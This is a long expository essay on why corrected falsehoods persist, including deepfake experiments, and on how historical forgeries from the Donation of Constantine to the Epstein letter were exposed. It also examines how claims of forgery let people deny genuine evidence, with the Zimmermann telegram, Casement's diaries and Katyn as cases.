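People may keep relying on a corrected claim because the correction leaves a gap in the story. If flammable materials did not cause the warehouse fire, the reader no longer knows what did, and an explanation known to be wrong may still feel better than none. Johnson and Seifert found that participants relied less on the original cause when given another, such as arson, which supports this explanation. Proof that the *Protocols* were copied from a French satire left a similar gap, because it did not tell frightened readers why Russia had had a revolution.

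Chan, Jones and colleagues found that detailed corrections were associated with larger improvements but also, to their surprise, with greater persistence of the false belief. They also found greater persistence when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the false claim.

A second explanation is that people remember the claim but forget the correction. This fits the evidence that the effects of corrections fade. Carey et al. (2025) tested two ways of reducing belief in election fraud. Some Americans read corrections from credible sources, while others learned beforehand how election security works. Both approaches worked about equally well at first, but only the effect of the advance information was still detectable in a later survey. Forgetting is at best part of the explanation, because the claim also influences people who remember the correction.

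In *Belief Echoes*, the political scientist Emily Thorson (2016) proposed that an attitude can outlast the belief that produced it. In three experiments, negative information about a politician continued to affect how people felt about the politician even when an immediate correction convinced them that it was false. Thorson calls these effects "belief echoes" and thinks they can arise in two ways. The bad feeling may remain without any deliberate thought, or people may reason that a politician who is falsely accused of one thing has probably done something else wrong.

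Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) offer a related account in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*. Someone who reads that an official took a bribe may immediately classify the official as dishonest. The correction retracts the claim about the bribe, but the reader may never revise the classification.

Not every study finds such echoes. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) combines three experiments on retracted accusations and reports no conclusive evidence that the accusations continued to affect how likeable people found the accused. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Belief echoes are therefore less well established than the basic finding about warehouse fires, but they matter more for politics, where a forger may be content to leave voters with a vague dislike.

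### Videos that viewers know are fake

Most of these experiments used written claims. A video might be harder to disregard because viewers seem to see the event themselves. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret, in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to having eaten meat.

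Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. In the first two experiments, a control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. The table shows the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

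| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, general warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, first | Not tested | Not tested | 53% | 12% |
| Bribe, second | 86% | 62% | 47% | 10% |
| Vegan influencer | 88% | Not tested | 56% | Not tested |

The specific warning helped, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the video. Some of them may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at warned participants who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. Almost half of these participants (64 of 129) still relied on it: 28 of 52 in the first experiment, 21 of 47 in the second and 15 of 30 in the third.

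Despite this figure, there is reason to doubt that half of all viewers would treat a known fake as evidence. The answer scale ran from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", and the group who thought the video was fake seems to include people who answered only "maybe yes". People who are unsure whether a video is fake can reasonably give it some weight.

The other reason is that participants judged a fictional man, John Carter, by a fake video within a fictional scenario, and some may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky use the same comparison to defend their method, noting that viewers readily call a film character guilty. But a viewer who does that is describing the plot, not mistaking the film for evidence. They concede that they cannot rule out such confusion among participants, although nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested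 it.

The general warning did not make people any more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it made them less likely to think Carter guilty. It apparently made them a little more wary of video in general, which is a drawback when a video is genuine.

A larger follow-up by Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (August 2026), reported two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. People read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman said she had seen a local politician at the wheel. The warning again reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but belief remained higher than among people who had read only the briefing.

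The researchers also tried to make the witness less believable. They first gave her an Indian accent instead of a British one, expecting prejudice to lower her credibility, but participants believed her more. British listeners may have been better at hearing flaws in an artificial voice with a familiar accent. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even with a warning and the fraud convictions, the video kept about half the effect it had with the doctor and no warning.

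Spearing and colleagues think this may be because the briefing offered no other suspect, leaving a gap in the story. A simpler explanation is that their warning said the content was "likely to be false", so anyone who took it literally had reason to suspect the politician slightly more than before. The politician was also fictional, so although the larger samples make the finding more reliable, the main doubt about what it means remains.

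Other recent studies have had mixed results. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports experiments in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to politicians. But in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade political deepfakes were not consistently more effective than the same false story in plain text. Some of the 443 participants formed memories of scandals that had never happened. A follow-up with 300 people found that the false stories had no measurable lasting effect on beliefs or memories after participants received a full explanation at the end. A careful explanation afterwards may do more than a one-line label beforehand, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

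### Fake video and false testimony

A fabricated video can also lead people to produce new evidence. In *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?* (Wade, Green and Nash, 2010), 60 participants each bet fake money on quiz questions while sitting beside another player, who was secretly working for the researchers and played honestly. The researchers then edited the footage so that this player seemed to keep money that belonged to the bank.

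The researchers then told all the participants that their partner was suspected of cheating. One third heard nothing more, another third heard that a video showed the cheating, and the rest watched the doctored video. The researchers asked everyone to sign a witness statement, but only if they had personally seen the cheating, and warned that it could lead to disciplinary action. According to the University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts*, nearly 40% of those who watched the video signed at the first request and another 10% at the second. Overall, they were three times as likely to sign as the others.

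The university's announcement concluded that almost half the viewers were prepared to believe the video over what they had seen themselves. But the experiment measured signatures, and people may sign for other reasons. *Encouraging eyewitnesses to falsely corroborate allegations* (Wright, Nash and Wade, 2015) repeated the procedure with 72 people and varied how friendly the experimenter was. Of these, 53% signed, and a friendly manner increased signing about as much as the fake video did. Only 7 of the 38 signers later invented details of the cheating when they chatted with a supposed fellow participant. Most of the others probably had no false memory and were going along with an accusation they thought was true, or helping someone they liked. In a companion study, however, *Innocent but proven guilty* (Nash and Wade, 2009), researchers accused the participants themselves of cheating, and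 some who saw a fake video came to believe they had done it.

No one in these experiments told participants that the video was fake before asking them to sign, so the results do not measure belief after a correction. They do suggest how a forgery could continue to have an effect after it is exposed. A signed statement would remain in the case file after someone proved the video fake, and it would look like independent evidence.

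### Corrections usually help

For several years, many journalists and researchers worried that corrections strengthened false beliefs. This worry came mainly from an experiment that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010, in which conservatives who read that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. If this effect were common, exposing a political forgery could strengthen belief in it.

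Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for this backfire effect on 52 political issues, with more than 10,100 participants, and reported in 2019 that no correction had triggered it. People generally moved toward the facts, even when they were awkward for their own side. Nyhan has since accepted that backfire is rare. He now thinks false beliefs last mainly because the benefit of a correction fades and because politicians and media keep repeating the claims.

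A correction may backfire, strengthening belief in the false claim, among people who distrust the correction. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) reports experiments in which people saw a correction without having seen the false claim. The experiments found no backfire, either immediately or after a delay. When participants had reason to be sceptical of the correction, their written answers showed some sign of a backfire, but their ratings did not. This evidence is weak, but it concerns the kind of reader who took a denial in the *Frankfurter Zeitung* as proof that the *Protocols* were real.

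Corrections also work on real political claims. Coppock et al. (2023) tested 21 widely shared pieces of misinformation in their original form during the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign. Seeing one raised false belief by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and a fact-check lowered it by 10.5 points. The drop was larger than the rise presumably because some participants already believed the claims. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites similar benefits in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

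These results are compatible with continued influence. Most corrections leave people better informed, but many do not fully undo the false claim's effect.

### What short experiments leave out

Corrections probably look more effective in the laboratory than they do against claims already in circulation. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 tests and found a correlation of 0.48 between correction and belief when researchers had invented the false claim, but only 0.14 when it came from the real world. Participants may have believed a real rumour for years and have friends who believe it too, whereas they have no history with an invented one.

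Experiments also usually present a false claim only once or twice, and the longest follow-ups generally last weeks. Political forgers and their sponsors repeat a claim for as long as it is useful. Repetition alone makes statements seem truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect in 182 studies. But researchers cannot randomly assign countries to decades of propaganda or to none, so they cannot simply extrapolate from laboratory figures to long campaigns.

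Averages are also a poor guide to organised belief because a small minority can sustain it. A correction that persuades 95% of people would count as a great success in an experiment. In a country of 40 million, the remaining 5% would be two million people, easily enough to support a newspaper or a party that keeps the forgery in print.

The closest thing to a long-term test comes from advertising. For more than fifty years, the makers of Listerine, an American mouthwash, falsely claimed that it helped against colds. A regulator then made them spend about $10 million on advertisements withdrawing the claim. Lewandowsky et al. (2012) describe a telephone survey that found a significant fall in belief, but 42% of Listerine users thought the company still promoted it as a cold remedy. Supposed medical benefits were a key reason for purchase for 57% of Listerine users, compared with 15% of people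 who bought a competing product. Some of that gap must exist because people who believed the claim were more likely to choose Listerine. But these beliefs persisted even though the company had stopped making the claim and had corrected it before a national audience. Apart from Henry Ford, the publishers of the *Protocols* never did any of this.

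## How were forgeries caught, and how long did it take?

Investigators have used much the same methods to catch forgeries for centuries. They check the language against the supposed date, question whoever supplied the item, compare it with other records, and examine the paper and ink. These checks have often taken only days once a competent person had the item and was free to examine it. Much of the delay came earlier, while the people who held the forgery avoided questioning it or kept it from anyone who might.

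### Words from the wrong century

In the Donation of Constantine, a forged medieval decree, the emperor thanks Pope Sylvester I for baptising him and curing his leprosy, and gives the popes Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, showed in 1440 that nobody in Constantine's time could have written it.

Valla noticed that Constantine issues the decree together with his "satraps". A satrap was a Persian governor, and Valla knew of no Roman writer who had used the word for officials at Rome. The decree also lists Constantinople among the chief seats of the Church, but in a later passage the emperor announces that he will build a city in his own name at Byzantium, which means Constantinople had not yet been founded.

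An anachronistic name sets an earliest possible date for a text, even one that imitates older language, because a writer cannot use a name before it exists. A copyist's slip might explain one anachronism, but Valla found many. He also asked why no historian of the period mentioned a pope taking over half the empire, and why the emperor's sons had not objected.

Valla had a motive to call the Donation of Constantine a forgery, because he worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting the pope over Naples. But anyone with the Latin classics could check his linguistic examples. Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman without that motive, had already questioned the document in 1433 because he could not find Constantine's gift in the early histories.

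Historians now date the Donation of Constantine to the eighth or ninth century, so it went without a full refutation for about 600 years or more, partly because few medieval readers knew how Latin had changed since Constantine's time. Valla's generation had to develop that knowledge before anyone could use it to date a document. Even then, Catholic historians kept defending the decree until about 1600.

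### The man who sold the letters

On 18 April 1887 *The Times* printed a facsimile of a letter with the signature of Charles Stewart Parnell, who led the Irish party in the House of Commons. Its writer regretted having to condemn the murder of Thomas Burke, a senior official stabbed in Dublin in 1882, and added that Burke had deserved it. Parnell told the Commons that night that the letter was a forgery. In 1888 the government appointed three judges to examine the newspaper's charges against him and his party.

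*The Times* had obtained this letter and others from Edward Houston, the secretary of a unionist organisation. Houston had bought them from Richard Pigott, a Dublin journalist who was short of money. The newspaper's manager admitted to the judges that he had never asked Houston where the letters came from.

Pigott gave evidence in February 1889. Parnell's lawyer, Charles Russell, asked him to write several words, including "hesitancy". Pigott wrote "hesitency", the same misspelling found in one of the supposed Parnell letters.

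The misspelling is famous, but it was not conclusive. If only one educated person in twenty spelled the word that way, the match would count heavily against Pigott, but he could have replied that he had picked up the spelling from letters he had handled for months. Pigott's own correspondence was better evidence. He had sworn that he knew nothing in advance about the newspaper's attack on Parnell, but Russell produced letters that Pigott had sent to the Archbishop of Dublin six weeks before the facsimile appeared, warning of the attack and offering to help defeat it.

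Pigott did not return for the next hearing. He had signed a confession and fled to Madrid, where he shot himself when the police came to arrest him.

This method works only if someone can find the supplier and force them to answer. Soviet forgers avoided this by mailing their forgeries anonymously. The 1982 American report in the Reagan Library notes that they also asked for no payment, so the recipient had no direct link to the sender and no chance to ask questions.

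### Documents compared with events

In the autumn of 1918 the US government published 68 documents in which German officers seemed to give orders to Lenin and Trotsky. Edgar Sisson had bought most of them in Petrograd from a journalist, Evgeni Semenov. Sisson represented the Committee on Public Information, the American wartime propaganda agency. Newspapers began printing the story on 15 September. *Russia*, an Australian and N.Z. Cable Association dispatch to New Zealand dated the next day, repeated the committee's claims as fact.

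The *New York Evening Post* challenged the documents within a week, and the left-wing journalist John Reed argued in a pamphlet that they were probably forgeries. According to History News Network's *Lessons from White House disinformation a century ago*, the committee's head, George Creel, accused the *Post* of giving "aid and comfort to the enemies of the United States".

Creel also asked historians for an opinion. The contents page of the Committee on Public Information's *The German-Bolshevik Conspiracy* (1918) dates his request to 18 October and the scholars' report to 26 October. This gave them eight days, which was very little time for such a collection. Of the two scholars, Samuel Harper taught Russian at the University of Chicago, but J. Franklin Jameson could not read it. They saw "no reason to doubt" 53 of the documents. According to EBSCO's *George F. Kennan Proves Russian Sisson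 Documents Are Fakes*, Harper later regretted this and wrote that he had let himself be used for patriotic and political reasons.

George Kennan (1956), an American diplomat turned historian, refuted the documents in *The Sisson Documents*. He started with what else would have to be true if they were genuine. The German General Staff would have had to run two offices in enemy territory without anyone else ever hearing of them. It would also have controlled the Bolshevik leaders during the peace talks at Brest-Litovsk, yet never used that control when they resisted its terms, even though it urgently wanted to move troops to the western front. When the talks broke down, Germany withdrew its real missions from Petrograd for their safety, but in the documents the secret offices keep working there throughout the renewed fighting.

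Kennan also relied on the absence of evidence. The German foreign ministry's files on the negotiations, which the Allies captured in the Second World War, contain no hint of such an arrangement, and it did not come up when the German parliament investigated the defeat of 1918. This absence matters because a record would be expected in the files of the people who supposedly ran the conspiracy, and because the investigators had every reason to look for it.

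Kennan then checked individual details. Eighteen documents carried the signature of a Colonel R. Bauer, whom Allied officials could not find in the German army lists. Semenov said the name was a cover for an officer called Bauermeister. A real intelligence officer named Bauermeister published his memoirs in the 1930s. One of the forgeries put him at a meeting with Bolshevik leaders near Petrograd in the summer of 1917, when he was serving with an Austrian army in the Carpathians. He also seemed to have heard of only one document in the series. Kennan thought it very unlikely that the author of 18 secret letters could have gone 16 years without learning that the American government had published them.

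Other mistakes were visible in the pamphlet itself. One letter, supposedly from the General Staff in Berlin, is dated 25 October 1917 and addressed to the government of People's Commissars. The Bolsheviks formed and named that government a day later if the date follows the Russian calendar, or two weeks later if it follows the German one. Sisson noticed something odd about the Berlin letterheads, but his note in the pamphlet says that the letter was probably written in Finland and that stationery was hard to get in Petrograd.

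Kennan found signs that the same typewriter had produced documents from supposedly separate offices. He concluded that Semenov's colleague Anton Ossendowski had probably forged many of them. A retired naval officer named Panov, who was described in one document as a German agent, had compared the handwriting years earlier and reached the same conclusion.

Some of this work had to wait for the originals, which disappeared after President Wilson left office in 1921 and turned up in a safe in 1952, at the end of President Truman's term. But the calendar mistake and the historical absurdities could be identified without the originals, so a government willing to listen could have rejected most of the documents in 1918.

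*The Sisson Documents and their 'distinguished place' in the history of disinformation* (Hamilton and Georgacopoulos, 2021) argues that the documents strengthened the Wilson administration's claim that the Bolsheviks were German stooges. American troops were already landing in Russia when newspapers printed the documents, so they did not win public support for the decision in advance. According to EBSCO, the end of the war soon overshadowed the pamphlet. Germany had given the Bolsheviks money, which made the invented orders easier to believe.

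### Paper and ink

In April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that it had Adolf Hitler's diaries. It had paid more than nine million marks for some sixty volumes, which its reporter Gerd Heidemann had bought from Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia who had forged them.

*Stern* had arranged a handwriting check a year earlier. To keep the diaries secret, it gave the examiners only a few sheets and did not tell them about the diaries. The samples of "genuine" Hitler handwriting they used for comparison included papers from Heidemann's own collection, which Kujau had also forged. The examiners found that the same person had written both sets, which was largely right. But a handwriting comparison can show only that two samples share a writer. To identify that writer, someone must independently establish who wrote one of the samples, and *Stern* had not done this.

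Government laboratories did not have this problem, because they tested materials whose history they knew. The paper glowed under ultraviolet light, which revealed a whitening agent that manufacturers did not use until after the war. The bindings contained polyester, which was also too recent. Archivists traced text in the diaries to a published collection of Hitler's speeches, whose mistakes Kujau had copied, much as Philip Graves had traced the *Protocols* to their source. The West German Federal Archives declared the diaries fake on 6 May, 11 days after *Stern* had presented them to the world's press.

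Material tests are better at exposing forgeries than at proving documents authentic. Modern paper proves that a supposedly old diary is fake, but a forger can avoid that mistake by buying blank notebooks from the right period. The tests also require the original document, which Captain Cuignet had when he caught the Henry forgery.

### A postmark after death

In December 2025 the US Justice Department released a large batch of files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in a New York jail on 10 August 2019. The files included a handwritten letter, apparently from Epstein to Larry Nassar, a former sports doctor in prison for sexual abuse. The letter seemed to accuse President Trump of sharing their interest in girls. On 23 December, as it spread online, the department said the FBI had confirmed it was fake.

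The department gave several reasons. The handwriting did not appear to match Epstein's. The postmark was from northern Virginia, although he had been in jail in New York, and it was dated three days after his death. The return address omitted his jail's name and the inmate number required on outgoing mail.

The date is weaker evidence than it looks, because a letter can wait in a prison mailroom for a few days. The place and the missing number are harder to explain. Readers might reasonably distrust a department that answers to Trump when it clears him, but the best clues were on the envelope, which the public could see.

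The letter had also gained credibility from being in a government file. Investigators keep false tips and crank mail as well as real evidence, so a genuine government file can contain a forgery. The department pointed out that releasing a document did not make its claims true. That warning would have been more useful if it had been attached to the letter from the start.

### A government team for catching forgeries

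None of these discoveries came from an organisation whose job was to find forgeries. The United States created one in 1981. Two decades earlier, the CIA had shown Congress 32 Soviet-bloc forgeries, but American officials answered few such forgeries in the 1970s. *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012) describes a widespread view in the State Department that even blatant fakes were better ignored, because a reply would dignify them.

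Dennis Kux, a career diplomat, formed the Active Measures Working Group with members from the State Department, the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Department and the US Information Agency, which handled American publicity abroad. The group met at most once a week and had no budget. Its method was to report, analyse and publicise.

Embassies and information offices around the world were responsible for reporting suspected forgeries. Guidance from March 1982, held in the Reagan Library, told press officers who suspected a forgery to ask the journalist for more time and to get the original if possible, along with its cover letter and wrapping. They were not to write on it, and were to send the exact text to Washington. The guidance also warned them not to point out too many mistakes, since the Soviets would learn from them. This was sensible, but a journalist has little reason to believe an embassy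 that will not explain why a document is false.

The group's analysts first judged an item's quality, since Soviet forgers were usually more professional than cranks. They then looked for small errors. The 1982 report reproduces a convincing forgery of an American document that had the wrong country code for the Netherlands and outdated instructions for lowering its classification. In 1983 the analysts examined forged cables, supposedly from the American embassy in Rome, that were meant to blame the United States for the shooting of Pope John Paul II. The spelling of "Brasilia" suggested that someone had translated the text from Russian.

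The analysts also asked who would benefit. This test is less reliable, because people with no connection to Moscow may share its aims. In July 1983 the group correctly announced that a recording of a conversation between President Reagan and Margaret Thatcher was a fake. The group nearly told CBS that the Soviets had made it, but held back because the main target seemed to be Thatcher. Six months later the British band Crass admitted making the tape.

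That caution came from experience. At an early press conference, an official of the Soviet news agency TASS had caught the group in factual errors, and Kux called it his "bleakest day in the Foreign Service". Afterwards he wanted every accusation to be strong enough to "get a grand jury indictment", which in American law requires only probable cause. *What's Old Is New Again* (Walton, 2022) compares his standard to proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is much stricter. But Kathleen Bailey, who later led the group, recalled that its members often knew a story came from the Kremlin and said nothing because they could not prove it.

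One of the group's clearest successes involved letters that the KGB sent in early July 1984 to the Olympic committees of 20 African and Asian countries. The supposed authors, the Ku Klux Klan, threatened to kill athletes who came to the Games in Los Angeles. Eleven days before the Games began, CIA analysts told senior officials why they thought the letters were Soviet. The senders had posted them within half an hour's drive of Washington, the grammar suggested a speaker of a Slavic language, and the Klan's name had a hyphen that the Klan did not use. Soviet media had picked up the story suspiciously fast.

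Walton thinks an American agent inside the KGB's Washington office probably told the FBI or CIA about the letters. If so, the language errors mainly gave officials evidence they could cite in public without endangering the agent. Published accounts of how a service caught a forgery may therefore leave out its best source.

The group publicised its findings in short reports. In October 1981 it sent 14,000 copies of the first, which was four pages long, to news organisations and others. From 1983 its members also travelled abroad to brief foreign officials and journalists. They showed people how the forgers had deceived them, which Kux thought worked better than an ideological attack on Moscow.

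The group's high point came in October 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev brought a heavily marked copy of its latest report to a meeting with George Shultz, the American secretary of state, and complained that it encouraged hatred of the Soviet Union. Shultz defended the report, though he had not read it, and Moscow disavowed the AIDS story within days. The two governments later agreed to hold meetings on disinformation and to exchange complaints by fax.

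The report clearly got Gorbachev's attention, but according to Walton, American officials had also put pressure on him by threatening to end joint AIDS research that Soviet scientists needed. Schoen and Lamb go much further, claiming that the group's work helped bankrupt the Soviet Union. That is hard to believe, because an American estimate put the cost of all Soviet active measures in 1980 at $3 billion, a tiny part of the Soviet economy, and the group could have added only a fraction of that.

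Politics limited the group as much as the difficulty of proving forgeries did. When Israeli officials gave the mayor of New York a forged transcript of talks between the American defence secretary and the Saudi government, Kux wanted to expose it. By his account, he was told to "go away and shut up". Regional specialists in the State Department worried that exposing a forgery would upset relations with other countries, and the CIA and FBI worried about revealing their sources. A secretary of state eventually tried to stop the group's publications, and Congress moved the work to another agency.

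The group also could not stop a forgery from coming back. The fake field manual FM 30-31B surfaced in 1975, and three years later propagandists used it to link the United States to the murder of the Italian politician Aldo Moro. The 1982 guidance warned that even sophisticated readers might accept a good forgery long after officials had denounced it. When the group ended in 1992, much of its expertise was lost. The CIA cut its staff for Slavic and Eurasian analysis by 42% over three years after the Cold War.

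### How long exposure took

The times in the table start on the day a forgery reached the public or the officials it was meant to influence. They end with the first strong public proof or authoritative finding that it was forged. Someone had usually objected much earlier, as Zinoviev did within days.

| Case | Published or delivered | Exposed | Time to exposure | Decision that mattered, and time to it |
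|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation of Constantine | 8th or 9th century | 1440 | About 600 to 700 years | No single decision |
| Pigott letters | 18 April 1887 | February 1889 | 22 months | Commons vote on a harsh Irish crime bill: same day |
| Henry forgery | 7 July 1898 | 30 August 1898 | Under 8 weeks | Deputies' vote to post the minister's speech: same day |
| *Protocols* | 1903 | August 1921 | 18 years | No single decision |
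| Sisson documents | 15 September 1918 | June 1956 | Almost 38 years | Sending troops to Russia: already decided |
| Zinoviev letter | 25 October 1924 | 1999 | 74 years | General election: 4 days |
| Hitler Diaries | 25 April 1983 | 6 May 1983 | 11 days | *Stern*'s purchase: began about two years before publication |
| *Patriot* AIDS letter | July 1983 | March 1992 | Almost 9 years | No single decision |
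| Olympic letters | Early July 1984 | August 1984 | About a month | Opening of the Games: about 3 weeks |
| Howard letters | Last week of the 1996 campaign | Same week | Almost at once | Federal election: within a week |
| Niger papers | 9 October 2002 | 7 March 2003 | 5 months | Congress's vote: 1 to 2 days; invasion: over 5 months |
| Epstein letter | December 2025 | 23 December 2025 | About a day | None known |

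Only the Howard letters and the Niger papers were publicly exposed before the decision at stake, which for the Niger papers was the invasion of Iraq. American officials knew the Olympic letters were forged before the Games began but did not publicly denounce them until the Games were ending. None of the athletes who received the threats withdrew, so the delay seems to have done no harm.

Forgeries were exposed fastest when people with reliable information could examine them and were willing to speak. Howard knew what he had written, and the Federal Archives had real Hitler documents. *The Times* and Creel's committee instead defended what they had published, so people believed the forgeries for months or years longer. *Stern* had two years to ask for an independent test of a complete diary. Government experts exposed the diaries less than two weeks after they received the volumes.

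## How does forgery make genuine evidence easier to deny?

Anyone who knows that forgeries exist has a reason to doubt genuine documents too, and a guilty person can exploit that doubt. In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) called this benefit the "liar's dividend". They argued that deepfakes would help people escape responsibility for things they had really said or done, and that claims of fakery would become more believable as the public learned how good the fakes were. Warning people about deepfakes could therefore help liars too. But people were calling genuine evidence fake long before deepfakes existed.

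### The Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram to his envoy in Mexico. If the United States entered the war, the envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance, money and German support for retaking Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers read the telegram and passed it to the American ambassador in London, and the Associated Press published it on 1 March.

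Many Americans thought the British had forged the Zimmermann telegram. The suspicion was reasonable, because Britain badly wanted the United States in the war and nobody would tell the public where the telegram came from. In a lecture released by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, the codebreaker William Friedman recalled that newspapers were full of talk of a hoax. One day of debate about the telegram in Congress fills 22 pages of the official record.

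*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in an American intelligence journal, describes the government's answer. Officials obtained the coded copy that the German embassy had sent to Mexico through Western Union's Washington office. They sent it to London, where an American embassy official decoded it with a British key. President Wilson could then truthfully say that his own people had obtained and decoded the telegram. A sceptic might still have objected that the British supplied the key, but an invented key would probably have produced nonsense when applied to the embassy's other telegrams.

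The public saw none of this. The secretary of state, Robert Lansing, told the Senate that the government could guarantee the telegram was authentic but could not reveal how it had obtained it. Most of the doubt ended when Zimmermann told an American journalist on 3 March, "I cannot deny it. It is true." He could have tried to deny it by citing small errors that German investigators noticed in the published text, such as "general" financial support where the original offered "generous" support.

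Lansing's guarantee was correct, but a government's word was poor evidence that a document was authentic. Eighteen months later, the same administration vouched for the Sisson documents, which were forged.

### Casement's diaries

Roger Casement, a former British consul who had joined the Irish independence movement, sought German help for a rising against Britain in 1916. A London court sentenced him to death for treason. While his supporters appealed for mercy, British officials circulated extracts from diaries in which he described sex with men. The Independent's *Tests prove Casement's 'Black Diaries' were not British plot* reports that the recipients included the Archbishop of Canterbury and Arthur Conan Doyle, and that the pleas for mercy almost stopped. Britain hanged Casement that August.

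In 1936 William Maloney published a book arguing that the British had forged Casement's diaries. He had never seen them and relied on hearsay from Casement's friends, but the government did not let researchers see them until 1959. Irish readers also had a precedent in Richard Pigott's forged letters.

In 2002 Audrey Giles, a forensic document examiner, compared the five volumes with Casement's known handwriting and found "many similarities and no significant differences", according to the Irish Times' *Academics say Casement's Black Diaries genuine following forensic examination*. In Aubane Historical Society's *The Casement Case*, James Horan, an American examiner, objects that Giles did no chemical tests on the ink and that her report contains no charts he could use to check her comparisons.

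Giles had already answered the point about ink, saying in a passage quoted in History Ireland's *Casement tried and tested* that any forger would have worked around the dates in the diaries, with materials of the period. She was right that ink would reveal little, because Casement's diaries, unlike the Hitler Diaries, must date from 1916 or earlier even if they are forged. Horan's complaint about the missing charts is more serious, since a finding that nobody else can check will not persuade people who distrust the examiner. In March 2026, Irish Political Review's *Casement* (2026) was still questioning Giles's objectivity because she had worked for London's Metropolitan Police for 13 years.

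The contents of the diaries are better evidence, and they make it very likely that the diaries are genuine. John Harris, a campaigner on the Congo who knew Casement, was sure the diaries were not Casement's until officials showed him one in 1916. It contained two or three facts that Harris believed no one in Europe knew except Casement and himself. A forger would also have taken a strange risk by producing several volumes when one was enough to smear Casement, because a mistake in any of them could have exposed them all.

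This was not strictly a liar's dividend, because Casement was dead before the public dispute began and most of the people who called the diaries forged seem to have believed it. The secrecy and the smear had given them good reason to be suspicious, and their suspicions persisted after the evidence no longer supported them.

### The Katyn massacre

The Soviet government, by contrast, knew it was guilty. In the spring of 1940 its secret police, the NKVD, murdered about 22,000 Polish officers, policemen and other prisoners on the orders of Stalin's Politburo. On 13 April 1943 German radio announced the discovery of Polish officers' bodies in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. Two days later the Soviet government replied that the Germans had captured the men in 1941 and killed them.

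The German announcement was true, but it came from Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry, and Moscow dismissed it as an invention of "Goebbels' slanderers". People who had rightly learned to distrust Goebbels were likely to think the announcement was false.

The historian Wasilewski (2020) describes in *The Katyn Lie* how Soviet security officers altered the evidence in the graves after the Red Army recaptured the area in September 1943. They forged documents dated from mid-1940 to mid-1941 and placed them beside the bodies to suggest that the men had still been alive after the spring of 1940. They also questioned nearly 100 people and threatened some of them with charges of collaborating with the Germans. Parfion Kiselov, who had told the truth to the Germans' investigators, withdrew his testimony in front of foreign journalists in January 1944.

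The Soviet leadership appointed a public commission on 12 January, after security officers had already written down their conclusions. The commission's report, issued twelve days later, is full of convincing detail (Soviet Special Commission, 1944). In it, a schoolteacher says she hid an escaped Polish prisoner after the Germans arrived in 1941. She produces a textbook in which she noted his name, Jusef Loeck. The same name appears on the Germans' list of men shot in 1940. Readers could check the name against the list, but nobody could question the teacher without Soviet permission.

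Soviet prosecutors submitted the report at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders, where the judges left Katyn out of their verdict. Moscow kept denying responsibility until 13 April 1990, when it admitted it in a statement through the news agency TASS, according to The Moscow Times' *On This Day* (2019). Throughout that time it had proof in the party's secret file on Katyn, which begins with the NKVD chief's proposal to execute the prisoners, according to Gregory's *Lenin's Brain*.

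It is less clear how many people the denial persuaded. Churchill and Roosevelt pressed the Polish government in exile to withdraw its request for a Red Cross investigation. They needed the Soviet army against Germany regardless of who had killed the officers, so the Soviet story may have been useful to them mainly as a reason not to look into the killings.

### What a false claim of fakery is worth

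Politicians today have a similar option when a scandal breaks. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024, *American Political Science Review*) measured how much it helps them, using five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read a transcript or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The researchers then showed each participant a randomly assigned response that they had written for the politician.

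In most of the experiments, the politician either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was fake. In the "uncertainty" version of the claim, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. In the "rallying" version, the politician blamed political opponents and called for supporters' loyalty. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. For the two experiments that used both text and video, the table shows how much each claim raised a combined measure of these answers compared with silence, in standard deviations.

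| Claim and format | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, text | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Rallying, text | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty, video | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Rallying, video | No clear effect | 0.14 |

With text stories, the effects are large for a single short statement. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw a false claim that the story was fake, 32% to 34% said the same. Even people from the opposing party became less hostile.

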